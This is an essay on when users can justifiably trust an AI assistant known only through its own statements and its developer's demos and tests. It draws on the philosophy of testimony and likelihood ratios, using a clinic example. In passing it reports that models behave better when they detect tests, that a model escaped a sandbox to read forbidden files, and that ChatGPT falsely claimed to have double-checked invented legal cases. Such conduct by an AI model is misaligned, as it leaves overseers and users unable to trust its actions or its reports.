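# Justified trust in AI systems known only through what they and their makers show

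## What does it mean to know an AI system only through what it and its maker show?

Most people who use an AI system cannot see the data that went into it or the company's internal test logs. They know it only through its own account of itself, examples of its work that the developer picked, and results of tests that the developer ran. How much trust this evidence justifies, if any, is partly a question for the philosophy of testimony, which asks when people may believe what others tell them, and partly a question of elementary probability.

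Suppose a small clinic is thinking of buying an AI assistant to answer staff questions about doses, drug interactions and referrals. The seller claims that the assistant warns users whenever its answer is unreliable. Staff could then act on answers that carry no warning and look up the rest. But if the claim is false, the clinic may be worse off than with no assistant, because staff will have stopped looking things up. The clinic has no view either way, so it starts by giving the claim a 50% chance of being true.

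There are three pieces of evidence about the assistant. A doctor asked it whether it warns users when it is unsure, and it said yes. The company demonstrated the assistant answering a question about a rare drug combination and marking its answer as doubtful. The company also published good test results on a set of medical questions. Each of these is a *channel*, a route by which evidence about a system reaches an outsider. Together they make up the system's *self-presentation*, meaning all the evidence that the system or its developer produces, selects or can alter.

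### Who shapes each channel

The assistant composed its answer to the doctor on the spot, so the wording depended on the model's dispositions at the time. The company had influenced the model earlier, in training, and continues to do so after the sale. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that developers keep revising their assistants and retain discretion over behaviour, persona and memory.

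The company did most to shape the demonstration, since it chose the question and may have tried forty others first. Real launches are similar. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch page for two versions of one language model, opens with what the models did before release. Among other things, they settled two unsolved questions about black holes, designed three electronic devices that worked, and took only 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Those results are a good guide to what the models can do at their best, but readers can't work out a failure rate from them.

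The company also produces the test report, from choosing the questions to writing up the results, but the model can affect the results too. A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use might behave better in the test. OpenAI lists this problem, known as evaluation awareness, among the limitations of its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra.

A model and its developer both shape the evidence about the model, and the two influences are worth distinguishing because either can make the evidence misleading without the other. A company can publish, in good faith, results produced by a misleading model, or it can leave out the bad runs of a model that describes itself accurately. Better training might fix the misleading model, but it would not make a company publish the runs it left out.

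### How a model comes to describe itself

Developers make a language model in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, they train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, using an algorithm that adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The network learns a great deal about the world this way, but the result is a general text predictor that will continue a drug leaflet as readily as a story about a lying robot. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, then rewards answers that score well with human or automated judges. Anthropic, for instance, uses this stage to train its models towards the values in its "constitution", a document that describes how the company wants them to behave.

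Pretraining text can contain little about the particular model, since people wrote most of it before the model existed. So post-training strongly influences what the model answers when someone asks about its reliability. If post-training rewards the sentence "I will tell you when I'm not sure," the model learns to produce it. Learning to flag the answers that are in fact unreliable takes different training, because the warnings have to match the errors. A developer might succeed at both or only at the sentence, and a user who asks about reliability would get the same answer either way.

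Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates the problem. In interviews with Mythos 5.1, the concern that came up most often was the validity of its *self-reports*, meaning its statements about its own states, knowledge, reasoning or conduct. The model often remarked that it might be answering positively only because of its training. That remark may be candid, but it came out of the same training as the answers it casts doubt on, so it can't be taken as proof of its own reliability either.

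A system card is a developer's description of a new model and the tests it went through. The cards have grown long. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews them, writes in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that the card for those models runs to more than 200 pages. Most of the tests in it are *developer evaluations*, which the company designed, ran or reported itself, though outside testers contributed some. The card is much franker than an advertisement. For example, Anthropic reports in it that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models.

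Unflattering results of this kind give a reader some reason to believe the flattering ones, but how much depends on what the company left out. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many internal discussions and asked it to check a near-final draft of the card's chapter on alignment. The model judged the draft accurate and wrote that its reservations "concern selection rather than accuracy". It named several omissions, including some gaps in test coverage that staff already knew about. Anthropic published the review with a reply, which is more than most readers of a test report get. But the company also built the reviewer, supplied the records and decided to publish the review, so the review is still part of how the company presents itself.

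### Trusting an answer, a system or a company

"We trust it" could mean several things at the clinic. A nurse who trusts one *answer* believes that this dose is right for this child and is willing to give it. Trusting the *system* means expecting it to do well on questions in general, including those nobody has asked yet. Trusting the *company* means relying on it for an honest test report and for next month's update, which could change the assistant's behaviour without anyone at the clinic noticing. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also distinguishes competence trust, which concerns skill, from alignment trust, which concerns having the right motives. The clinic could be sure that the company means well but doubt that it knows how to test a medical product.

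These kinds of trust don't follow from one another. A poor system still gives some good answers. A good system can do one task well and the next very badly, which is why *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI tools for lawyers, calls for trust in particular functions rather than in the tool as a whole. The psychologist Robert Hoffman gave his word processor as an example. He was confident that it would handle simple documents and just as confident that it would crash on long ones full of images.

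In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) thinks people should by default defer to AI systems that have a well-established advantage over them, but makes an exception for questions outside the domain where testing has shown the system to work. If a company tested its assistant only on adult doses, a nurse who asks it about a dose for a sick child has little evidence that the answer is reliable.

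### Warranted and calibrated trust

Researchers on automation treat *trust* as a state of the user and *trustworthiness* as a property of the system, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) explains. *Reliance* is what the user does. In an example from *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a physician delegates the task of making predictions to a medical AI and relies on it by accepting them. A nurse can distrust a tool and still rely on it because the clinic requires it.

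*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives the most useful definitions for the clinic. Under these definitions, a person trusts a model when she believes it can keep some "contract" and accepts that she is vulnerable if it does not. The contract is whatever behaviour she is counting on, written down or not. If she sees no risk, trust is not involved. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract.

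The clinic's contract is that the assistant flags its unreliable answers. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, similarly count honesty about the limits of one's knowledge among the behaviours a trustworthy AI source should show. Flagging unreliable answers is different from being accurate. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right only half the time, but whose mistakes follow a pattern the user can learn, so she can trust it on the cases where it does well. By the same reasoning, an assistant that got half its answers wrong and flagged exactly those would keep the clinic's contract, while one that was right 95% of the time and never flagged anything would break it.

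Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* only if the model's actual trustworthiness causes it. Their test is whether the user's trust would fall if the model were made worse. Trust based on an attractive interface fails this test, since the interface would look the same with a worse model behind it. The model may still be trustworthy, in which case the user is right for a bad reason. They also propose running the test as an experiment, in which researchers measure trust, worsen or improve the model, and measure trust again.

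The clinic cannot handicap the assistant, but it can ask whether the evidence it has would have looked different if the assistant did not flag its errors. For an outsider, then, trust is warranted if it is supported by evidence that would have been different had the system been untrustworthy.

*Calibrated trust* is trust whose strength matches how reliable the system is at the task in hand. The idea goes back to John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), and *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes the failures of too much and too little trust as blind acceptance and blanket rejection. Jacovi and colleagues treat "calibrated" as another word for "warranted", but trust can be one without being the other. Suppose the clinic is 90% confident in each unflagged answer because it likes the company's website, and 90% of those answers happen to be right. Its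 trust is calibrated by luck but not warranted. Another clinic might overreact to sound evidence, so that its trust has a warranted source but is too strong.

Benk and Sokol (2026) object in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibration requires someone who can tell which outputs were correct. They describe a hiker whose AI tool correctly picks out the shorter of two paths. The path has no shelter, a storm comes, and the hiker slips and injures his head. The tool was right about the distance, but distance was not what mattered most, so it is unclear whether his trust was well placed. Benk and Sokol conclude that calibration suits well-defined problems but misleads when the goals and options are unclear.

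The objection has force at the clinic. Anyone can check a dose in a reference book, but there may be no answer to look up, even afterwards, on whether a patient should have waited a week before seeing a specialist. Unless people know which of the assistant's answers were unreliable, they can't tell whether it flagged them. The sensible response is to limit the claim to questions with checkable answers, and not to extend the trust earned on those questions to others.

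### How far evidence should move the clinic

Asking whether the evidence would have been different invites a yes or a no, and usually the truth is somewhere in between. The *likelihood ratio* measures where. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The rule for using it is short:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the clinic judges that a company whose assistant flags its errors would publish a test report this good 90 times in 100, and that a company whose assistant does not would do so 30 times in 100. The ratio is 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the even starting odds of 1 to 1 by 3 gives 3 to 1, so the probability that the claim is true rises from 50% to 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

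The clinic needs both numbers, because it can learn nothing from the 90 alone. If the assistant would answer "yes, I warn you" 99 times in 100 whether or not it actually gives warnings, the ratio for that answer is 1 and the clinic should stay at 50%, however reassuring the doctor found the conversation. A ratio below 1 would count against the claim.

Jacovi and colleagues note that companies with large budgets tend to build both better interfaces and better models. A good interface is therefore probably a little more common among trustworthy systems, so its ratio is slightly above 1. Trust based on the interface still fails their test. The clinic may give the correlation a little weight, but it would be unwise to rely on it, because a company with a weak model can also hire a good designer.

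### The strict case

In the strict case, the clinic has only shaped channels. It has no *independent channel*, meaning one whose result neither the system nor its developer can determine or select. This makes the ratios harder to estimate, because the clinic has to guess what a company with a bad assistant would have managed to show.

They are also harder to combine. If the statement, the demonstration and the test report each had a ratio of 3, multiplying them would give odds of 27 to 1, or about 96%. But multiplying is valid only if each piece of evidence keeps its full ratio after the clinic has accounted for the others. One company trained the assistant, staged the demonstration and wrote the report. If it was willing to make its product look better than it is in one of these, it was probably willing to do so in the others, so the second and third pieces may add very little.

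Real users usually have somewhat more than this, including incident reports. In one of thousands of trials run by an outside partner evaluating Fable 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in the partner's sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and read files it should not have had access to. The partner noticed, searched its records and found that the earlier Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught this and other recent incidents that its internal evaluations missed. Even so, news of an incident can reach the clinic through the developer. The public can read about the sandbox incident in Anthropic's own card, where the company also mentions two further observations by outside partners that it cannot describe without a third party's approval.

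The clinic's staff can also check the assistant's answers themselves. They can compare a dose with the reference book, or learn a week later that a drug interaction the assistant dismissed has put a patient in hospital. They can also disagree with it. Lange counts disagreement from a comparably reliable human expert as a reason to withhold deference, and the clinic has such experts on its staff. This evidence comes slowly, a few cases at a time, and people vary in how well they use it. Its one advantage over everything the company supplied is that the questions came from patients.

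## When may a hearer take a speaker's word, and does a chatbot count as a speaker?

The doctor asked the assistant whether it warns users when it is unsure, and it said yes. If a colleague had given her that answer about himself, it would have been *testimony*, which in philosophy means telling someone something, in speech or writing, in a way that invites belief. People learn most of their history and science this way, and philosophers disagree about what entitles people to believe what they are told.

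The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* introduces the disagreement with two people who each tell a hearer that a team won last night. One is a friend she knows to be a reliable sports reporter, and the other is a stranger she knows nothing about. She is clearly justified in believing the friend, but it is much less clear whether she is justified in believing the stranger. The assistant starts out in roughly the stranger's position.

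### Needing reasons to believe

*Reductionists* hold that believing a speaker requires positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated *defeater*, a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief, such as learning that the speaker slept through the match. Reductionists are so called because they reduce trusting people to perception, memory and inference. The hearer takes in the report, remembers that reports like it have usually turned out true, and infers that this one probably is.

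The classic source is the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748). Hume argued that we can learn only from experience that two things are connected, including a report and the fact it reports. Experience has also taught us that reports tend to match the facts because people have tolerable memories, some inclination to tell the truth, and a sense of shame when others catch them in a lie. Without these traits, Hume thought, we would have no reason to trust anyone's word. He saw grounds for suspicion when witnesses are few, contradict each other, hesitate, insist too loudly, or "have an interest in what they affirm".

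*Global* reductionism holds that a hearer needs evidence that people's reports are mostly true, and can then apply it to any report. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could collect this evidence. To find out whether Alice tells the truth, a hearer might ask Bill, but then she needs to know whether Bill is truthful, and asking Carly about Bill raises the same problem. The checking either goes in a circle or never ends. She could check the facts herself, but no one has time to confirm more than a small fraction of what others have told them about history or medicine. Elizabeth Fricker, herself a reductionist, added that "testimony" groups together reports of very different quality. For example, people are good authorities on what music they like but often poor ones on politics.

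Fricker defends *local* reductionism instead. The hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion, and she has a duty to watch for signs that the speaker is untrustworthy. If a friend has told her about new pets before, and each time she went round and saw the animal, she has reasons to trust the friend about pets and did not need Bill to get them.

The main objection is that this requirement is too strict. A three-year-old has confirmed hardly anything her parents tell her, yet surely learns from them. A tourist who asks a passer-by the way to his hotel knows almost nothing about the man, yet still seems justified in following the directions. One reply is that the situation itself gives the tourist more evidence than it appears. Some philosophers also point to findings in social psychology that people are not very good at noticing false reports. Others dispute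 this reading of the evidence, but if it is right, watching speakers closely gives less protection than Fricker hoped.

Both versions offer little support for trusting a source whose credentials all come from itself. The record that supports trusting testimony in general comes from humans talking to each other, and it's unclear why it should carry over to a new kind of machine. On the local version, the clinic has almost no evidence that counts. The assistant's answer is what's in question, so asking it again whether it is honest would be circular. Coady's regress at least passed from one speaker to another, from Alice to Bill to Carly, but here the assistant would be vouching for itself. The test report is the company's testimony, and although staff saw the demonstration themselves, the company picked the case.

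### A default right to believe

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, rejected Hume's view that trust comes from experience. If it did, it would be weakest in small children and grow as they learned. Instead, children trust almost everyone and become choosier with experience. Reid concluded that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, with some innate sense of when to doubt them. *Non-reductionists* accordingly hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt.

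Later defenders gave the default other foundations. Coady argued from the fact that people understand each other, since nobody could learn or translate a community's language if its reports bore no relation to the facts. Tyler Burge started from reason. According to *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013), he thinks hearers have two default entitlements, one to rely on their understanding of a message and one to rely on the rationality of its source, unless they have contrary evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports that he later extended this work to the use of computers, so a non-reductionist needn't assume that the default covers only human speakers.

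Critics reply that the default permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey, who is not a standard reductionist either, imagines someone walking home who sees a group of aliens drop a notebook. It appears to be written in English and to report that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. She has no evidence against the report, but she also has no idea whether the marks mean to the aliens what they mean to her, or whether aliens keep diaries sincerely, ironically or as fiction. Lackey concludes that it would be irrational to believe the notebook, and therefore that a lack of reasons for doubt is not enough to justify belief.

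Some non-reductionists don't share the intuition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* credits Green with a more interesting reply. Suppose someone suddenly finds herself in an unfamiliar room and sees objects through what looks like a window. For all she knows, it could be a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. If she may believe her eyes without first ruling that out, it is hard to see why the notebook's reader needs to do more. The parallel does challenge Lackey's view, but it seems possible to draw the opposite conclusion from it. A person who has just arrived in a room she knows nothing about might also be wise to withhold judgment about what she sees through the window.

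The assistant is less alien than the notebook, because its English comes from human writing and the clinic knows who sells it. But the company is trying to sell the assistant, while the aliens weren't selling anything. Non-reductionists can take that into account. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson argue that someone with a default right to believe must still be alert to defeaters, and the clinic can easily find two. The company profits if buyers believe the claim, which makes it Hume's interested witness. Post-training can also teach a model to say it will give warnings without teaching it to give them.

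Even if the clinic set those doubts aside, the default would still be weak, because most of the reasons for it don't apply to the assistant. Reid justified it by the nature that speakers and hearers share. A nurse can presume that another nurse remembers and notices things much as she does, and that he grew up among people who objected to being lied to. A language model's habits come from its training, and the clinic can't presume that this training rewarded truth rather than the appearance of it without looking into the particular product's history.

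Hume's reason for trusting testimony was that liars risk shame, or more broadly that they have something to lose. In the best case, he thought, witnesses have a reputation to protect and are reporting events so public that someone would surely catch a lie. A pharmacist who misleads a doctor about a dose could lose her licence. We don't know of anything the assistant cares about that it would lose by misleading a doctor. The company can lose customers and lawsuits, which gives us some reason for trust, though more for a claim in a brochure than for a remark the model made in one conversation. But the failure that matters here is a wrong answer given without a warning, and that might go unnoticed even in the clinic where it happens.

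Hume also wanted many witnesses, but extra witnesses add much only if they are independent. Suppose ten pharmacists separately vouch for a drug, and each is twice as likely to do so if it works as if it doesn't. Their combined likelihood ratio is 2^10, or 1,024, which raises even odds to a probability above 99.9%. If ten clinics each ask their copy of the same assistant whether it warns users, and every copy answers yes, they have learned about as much as one clinic would, because the copies are not independent.

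### Dividing the work between speaker and hearer

Several philosophers have tried to combine the attractive parts of both views. Fricker once proposed that adults need positive reasons but children in the developmental phase do not. This handles the three-year-old's case but doesn't change the clinic case, where everyone is an adult.

Lackey's own hybrid view requires the speaker to be reliable and the hearer to have some reasons of her own, but only enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational. The notebook's reader doesn't meet the hearer's requirement because she has no reasons at all, while a tourist asking for directions plausibly has a few.

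A hearer may be unable to tell whether a speaker is actually reliable, which is a problem for views that make the hearer's justification depend on that reliability. Suppose Rebecca, who is reliable, tells a driver that one motorway has heavy traffic, and Umar, who isn't, tells him that another is clear. As far as the driver can tell, they are equally good sources, so it would be odd if he were justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnett raised this case against *testimonial reliabilism*, the view that a hearer's justification consists in the reliability of the processes that led to the belief. The case is also awkward for Lackey's hybrid view.

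Two assistants could take the place of Rebecca and Umar. Both answer yes to the doctor's question, and both come with a good demonstration and a good test report, but only one flags its errors. A hybrid theorist could say that staff are justified in believing the assistant that flags its errors and not in believing the other. That might be the right verdict for someone who already knows which assistant is which, but the clinic has to decide which one to buy without knowing.

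### Giving one's word

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think that the views above miss what is special about telling. A speaker who tells someone that the shop is open gives her word as well as producing evidence about the shop. On Hinchman's definition, the hearer must recognise three intentions in her: that he gain a reason to believe what she asserts, that he recognise this intention, and that he gain the reason directly by recognising it.

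This is the *assurance view*. Its main argument contrasts assurances with ordinary evidence. A woman's fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that she was there, whether or not she meant to leave it. An assurance, however, counts in favour of a claim only because the speaker meant it to. Proponents infer that the reason a hearer gets from an assurance is not evidence.

Lackey objects with a case about an eavesdropper. A speaker assures her friend that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears without either of them noticing. Evelyn knows as much about the speaker as the friend does and is just as good at judging what people tell her. Only the friend received an assurance, but it doesn't seem to make his belief any better supported than hers.

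This objection looks right about justification. But an assurance also entitles the friend to complain if the shop turns out to be closed, and a clinic might care a lot about that. A "yes" from the assistant is an assurance only if the assistant has the intentions Hinchman describes, or if someone who has them vouches for the answer. The company could give an assurance by promising in the contract that the assistant flags its unreliable answers, and agreeing to pay for harm when it doesn't.

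Such a promise would also be evidence, because it is expensive to make if the product is bad. If 60 in 100 companies with a good assistant would sign, but only 10 in 100 companies with a bad one, the signature has a likelihood ratio of 6. Evelyn, reading a copy of the contract in the clinic across the road, could use that evidence just as well.

### Learning from words

Many philosophers hold that a hearer can get knowledge from a speaker only if the speaker has it, much as people can remember only what they once knew. Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a teacher whose creationism stops her from believing that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. But she has read the textbooks and teaches her class that it did. The children seem to gain knowledge that Stella lacks, since she doesn't believe what she teaches them. Lackey argues that we learn from speakers' words rather than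 their beliefs, and that the words have to be reliable.

A defender of the older view can answer that the people who wrote the textbooks did know, and that their knowledge reached the children through Stella. But a defender who says this has already accepted that a link in the chain can pass on knowledge without believing anything, which is the point that matters for chatbots.

Lackey's view is therefore the most favorable to the assistant. The clinic doesn't have to decide whether the assistant has beliefs or "really knows" that it is unsure. It is enough if warnings appear on the answers that are likely to be wrong. But Stella's words are reliable because she sticks to a textbook that biologists wrote, and a parent or head teacher would probably notice if she stopped. The clinic still needs to know what ties the assistant's warnings to its errors. The assistant's own assurance that something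 does wouldn't settle this, because the clinic would need a reason to rely on that assurance too.

### Does a chatbot tell anyone anything?

Lackey reserves the word "testimony" for persons, because they have intentions, desires and motives. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds this restriction throughout the field and traces it to the assumptions that a testifier intends to testify, can be judged as a rational and responsible agent, and can be trusted, not merely relied on. Fricker, for instance, calls a recorded announcement at a railway station "fake testimony", although she accepts that a passenger can learn the departure time from it.

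Whether these assumptions rule out chatbots depends a lot on what it takes to assert something. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) propose two requirements. The entity's outputs must have a descriptive function, which is roughly the function of being true or informative, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement, since its outputs only have to be probable continuations of a text. Further training for correctness may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think that even these models fail the second requirement.

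*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) sets out Butlin and Viebahn's account of sanctions in three parts. Hearers keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People can keep track of a chatbot's credibility, and training on human ratings may make the chatbot sensitive to this. To show why the third part is necessary, Butlin and Viebahn describe a thermometer with a button that users press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Users track its accuracy and it responds, but nobody would say that it asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for its credibility to matter to it, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

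Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a similar conclusion from a broader premise. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but shows no sign of grabbing a favourite toy and running. The child doesn't grasp what the words commit him to. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't testify because they can't be responsible for what they do, including the claims they make. They conclude that a machine's output is "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for it.

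One of Brandom's own examples shows that the last phrase is too strong. He imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" in front of red things. The parrot doesn't know what red excludes or implies, but Brandom allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is there, as she could from a photocell. Sparrow and Flenady accept that someone may watch a machine over time, conclude that its outputs match the facts, and form beliefs on that basis, provided she takes responsibility for doing so. A nurse who has seen the assistant get 500 doses right has evidence about the next one even if nobody vouches for it, though there may be nobody who has to answer for its mistakes.

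Sparrow and Flenady recognise that vouching has its own weakness, since the person who vouches may have little ability to verify what the machine produces. They say that a person who vouches well usually needs some way to assess whether the machine works properly, and a standing in the community based on a record of sound judgment. As far as the clinic knows, a company's sales director has neither.

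Williams and Bayne think both camps treat assertion as all or nothing. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when her father asks what she did today is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, though she may have only a hazy grasp of the words, of other minds and of the rules about saying true things. Williams and Bayne call this *proto-assertion* and think chatbots do it too, with a different mix of abilities. Chatbots switch between stating, asking and pretending, and they can defend or retract a statement when challenged. The self-calibrating thermometer can't do any of that, so Williams and Bayne can deny that it is a proto-asserter.

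They also reject the idea that a chatbot merely speaks for its maker, as a girl does when her father sends her to ask a shopkeeper for flour. In an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, no person thought of or meant what the chatbot says. The idea fits better where an organisation adopts an AI system's outputs as its own, for example when a police department uses one to issue traffic fines. A company could adopt its assistant's warnings in the same way, but it does not do so just by selling the assistant.

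Proto-assertion seems a fair description of what chatbots do. It is less helpful in deciding whether to believe them, because none of the listed features measures truthfulness. In a single conversation, a system that withdraws a statement because it was wrong can look exactly like one that withdraws it because the user objected.

Freiman and Boaz Miller earlier proposed calling such output *quasi-testimony*. Output qualifies if the machine's designers built it to come across enough like testimony, and if it conforms to a norm like those that govern human testimony. Freiman has since replaced this with "AI-testimony", which requires that an AI generate the content without direct human involvement, that the output state or imply a proposition, and that the hearer experience it much as she would a human's testimony. A phone reading out a brother's text message doesn't count, since that is the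 brother's testimony. These definitions are useful for sorting cases, but they rely partly on how human an answer sounds, which is one of the easiest things for a designer to change and has no obvious connection with whether the dose it gives is right.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, takes the most sceptical view of whether chatbot outputs mean anything, but is relaxed about whether people can gain knowledge from them. He argues that the outputs are literally meaningless, because no one with intentions produced them, but that users play a game of make-believe in which a character is speaking. His main example is ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a therapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and he thought she was deluded. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than someone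 who cries at a play.

Mallory argues that people can learn about the world through make-believe, and that they do so whenever they "ask" a pocket calculator for a sum. A Ouija board supports the same sort of game but teaches nobody about the world, because nothing in its workings connects the letters with the facts. On his view, then, whether to trust a particular chatbot depends on things like its architecture, its training data and how open it is to probing by third parties. Williams and Bayne object that his account leaves too little difference between a chatbot and a calculator, and they may be right. Still, Mallory separates what an output means from whether to believe it, and for the clinic that is the more useful half of the paper. Unfortunately, the company holds nearly all the information on his list.

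### Informants and instruments

The philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants and mere sources of information underlies much of this dispute. An informant tells people things, while a mere source, such as a clock, a thermometer or the rings of a tree stump, is something people learn from by observing it. A person can be either. A patient is an informant when he reports that he has a fever and a source when someone feels that his forehead is hot.

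In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) suggests that language models might be more like reliable clocks. In his view, assertion depends on a kind of respect that present models are incapable of. This respect is a disposition to consider what the other person is trying to find out and to get things right for them. He adds that some animal signals fit neither of Craig's categories well and may be a better comparison.

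If the assistant is an informant, the clinic needs to know whether it is competent, whether it is sincere, and what would happen to it if it misled someone. Good evidence would be a long record of candour, including when it was inconvenient, and some sign that the assistant faces consequences when it is wrong. If the assistant is an instrument, sincerity is irrelevant, and the clinic needs a calibration record that compares its readings with the truth under the conditions in which staff will use it.

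Staff could test the assistant's warnings by asking it 200 questions with known answers. Suppose it gets 160 right and 40 wrong, and flags 16 of the right answers and 36 of the wrong ones. Of the 148 answers without a flag, 4 are wrong, or just under 3%. A nurse could use that error rate even if she had no opinion on whether a machine can assert anything.

Treating the assistant as an instrument is probably safer in most respects, since the clinic doesn't have to judge the character of something that may not have one. The clinic could still be deceived, though. Paul Faulkner argues that testimony calls for more caution than perception because people can deceive and objects can't, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in reply that a testifier could be a reliable robot with no freedom to lie. But people can use objects to deceive, for example by planting fakes or selling thermometers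 with a rigged scale, so the clinic has to consider the maker's intentions even if the assistant has no will of its own.

Language models are also awkward instruments. A thermometer's reading doesn't depend on what the user wants the temperature to be, but ratings by human judges helped to shape the assistant's answers, so a reassuring answer may partly reflect what those judges found reassuring. A thermometer also measures only one quantity, so if it is right in ice water and in boiling water, it will probably be about right in between. An assistant's accuracy on adult doses gives no comparable assurance about children's doses, and accuracy on either gives none about whether to refer a patient. Treating the assistant as an instrument therefore requires more testing than the comparison with a thermometer suggests. It also matters who does the testing, because a manufacturer's claim that its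 thermometer is "accurate to 0.1 degrees" is again testimony.

*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis on AI and testimony, recommends a compromise in which people treat an AI system as if it were a human testifier but remember that this is a model, like a model in science. The concept of testimony then doesn't have to be stretched to cover AI. The model could help the clinic think of questions, such as whether the assistant has an interest in the answer or has been right before. It fails for questions that depend on something only a human testifier has, such as a licence that can be revoked.

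### People choose what they show, too

A defender of the assistant could accuse the clinic of a double standard. The doctor can't look inside a new pharmacist's head either. She knows him through what he tells her, the work he lets her see and a CV he wrote himself. The defender would say that if she can trust him on that evidence, she should be able to trust the assistant on the same kind of evidence.

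Part of the answer is that he didn't choose all of it. People give themselves away when they blush, lose their temper or get careless late in a shift, and as the assurance theorists' fingerprint shows, such evidence counts whatever anyone intended. Sparrow and Flenady, drawing on Wittgenstein, go further and think that our whole ability to tell real remorse from pretended remorse depends on faces, voices and bodies, and that machines have none of the right sort. This is partly right, but relying on it heavily would be a mistake, because if people really are poor at spotting false reports, watching the pharmacist's face is not a good way to find out whether he checked the dose.

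More importantly, although the pharmacist picked his referees, he didn't pick his examiners, his licensing body or the patients who might have complained about him. They could have kept him from reaching the clinic, and he couldn't decide what they would report. He also has the human memory, upbringing and fear of disgrace that were the reason for the default right. The doctor may never think about any of this when she takes his word, which is perhaps why the two cases look alike.

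Without those things, the objection succeeds. An anonymous blogger with a polished profile and no checkable history is in much the same position as the assistant, and hearers should be wary of both. But it would be wrong to demand certainty from the assistant, since people don't provide it either. Goldberg describes Wilma, who has known Fred for years and has always found him reliable. One day Fred makes up a story about where a friend has been, and nothing in his manner shows that he made it up. Wilma isn't careless to believe him. The story happens to be true, but Goldberg thinks she still doesn't know it.

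In some ways a model is easier to examine than a person. A tester can ask it the same question a thousand times without it remembering the earlier attempts. Researchers can also study its internal activity. Williams and Bayne cite work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns in the internal activity of two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true, and true ones as false. The clinic could ask the repeated questions itself, but unless the company publishes the numbers that make up the model, only the company and the people it gives access can examine or alter the internal activity.

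## Can a source prove its own reliability?

In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge ordered two New York lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty. The lawyers had cited court rulings that ChatGPT made up to support a client's injury suit against an airline. They continued to defend the rulings after the airline's lawyers and the court couldn't find most of them.

One of the two, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" about one of the invented cases. It answered that the rulings it had supplied were real and that he could find them in the standard legal databases. Magnus adds in *On trusting chatbots* that ChatGPT said it had double-checked, although it couldn't consult those databases. An assistant with a search tool could have checked, but a user couldn't tell from the words "I have double-checked" whether it had.

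Schwartz gave the court two accounts of the exchange. In May he wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", as if he had believed the answer. In June he said that he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel held the change of story against him, so it is unclear whether the answer ever reassured anyone. In the June account, "yes, it exists" could have confirmed his suspicion only because several people, including Schwartz, had looked for the case and failed to find it. Without those searches, he could have learned almost nothing from the answer.

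### A gauge checked against its own readings

One of the invented rulings, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself to support its conclusion. Few people would fall for that, but the same mistake can be harder to spot. Thomas Reid defended trust in other people's word, but he still thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that the man would say yes whether he was honest or not.

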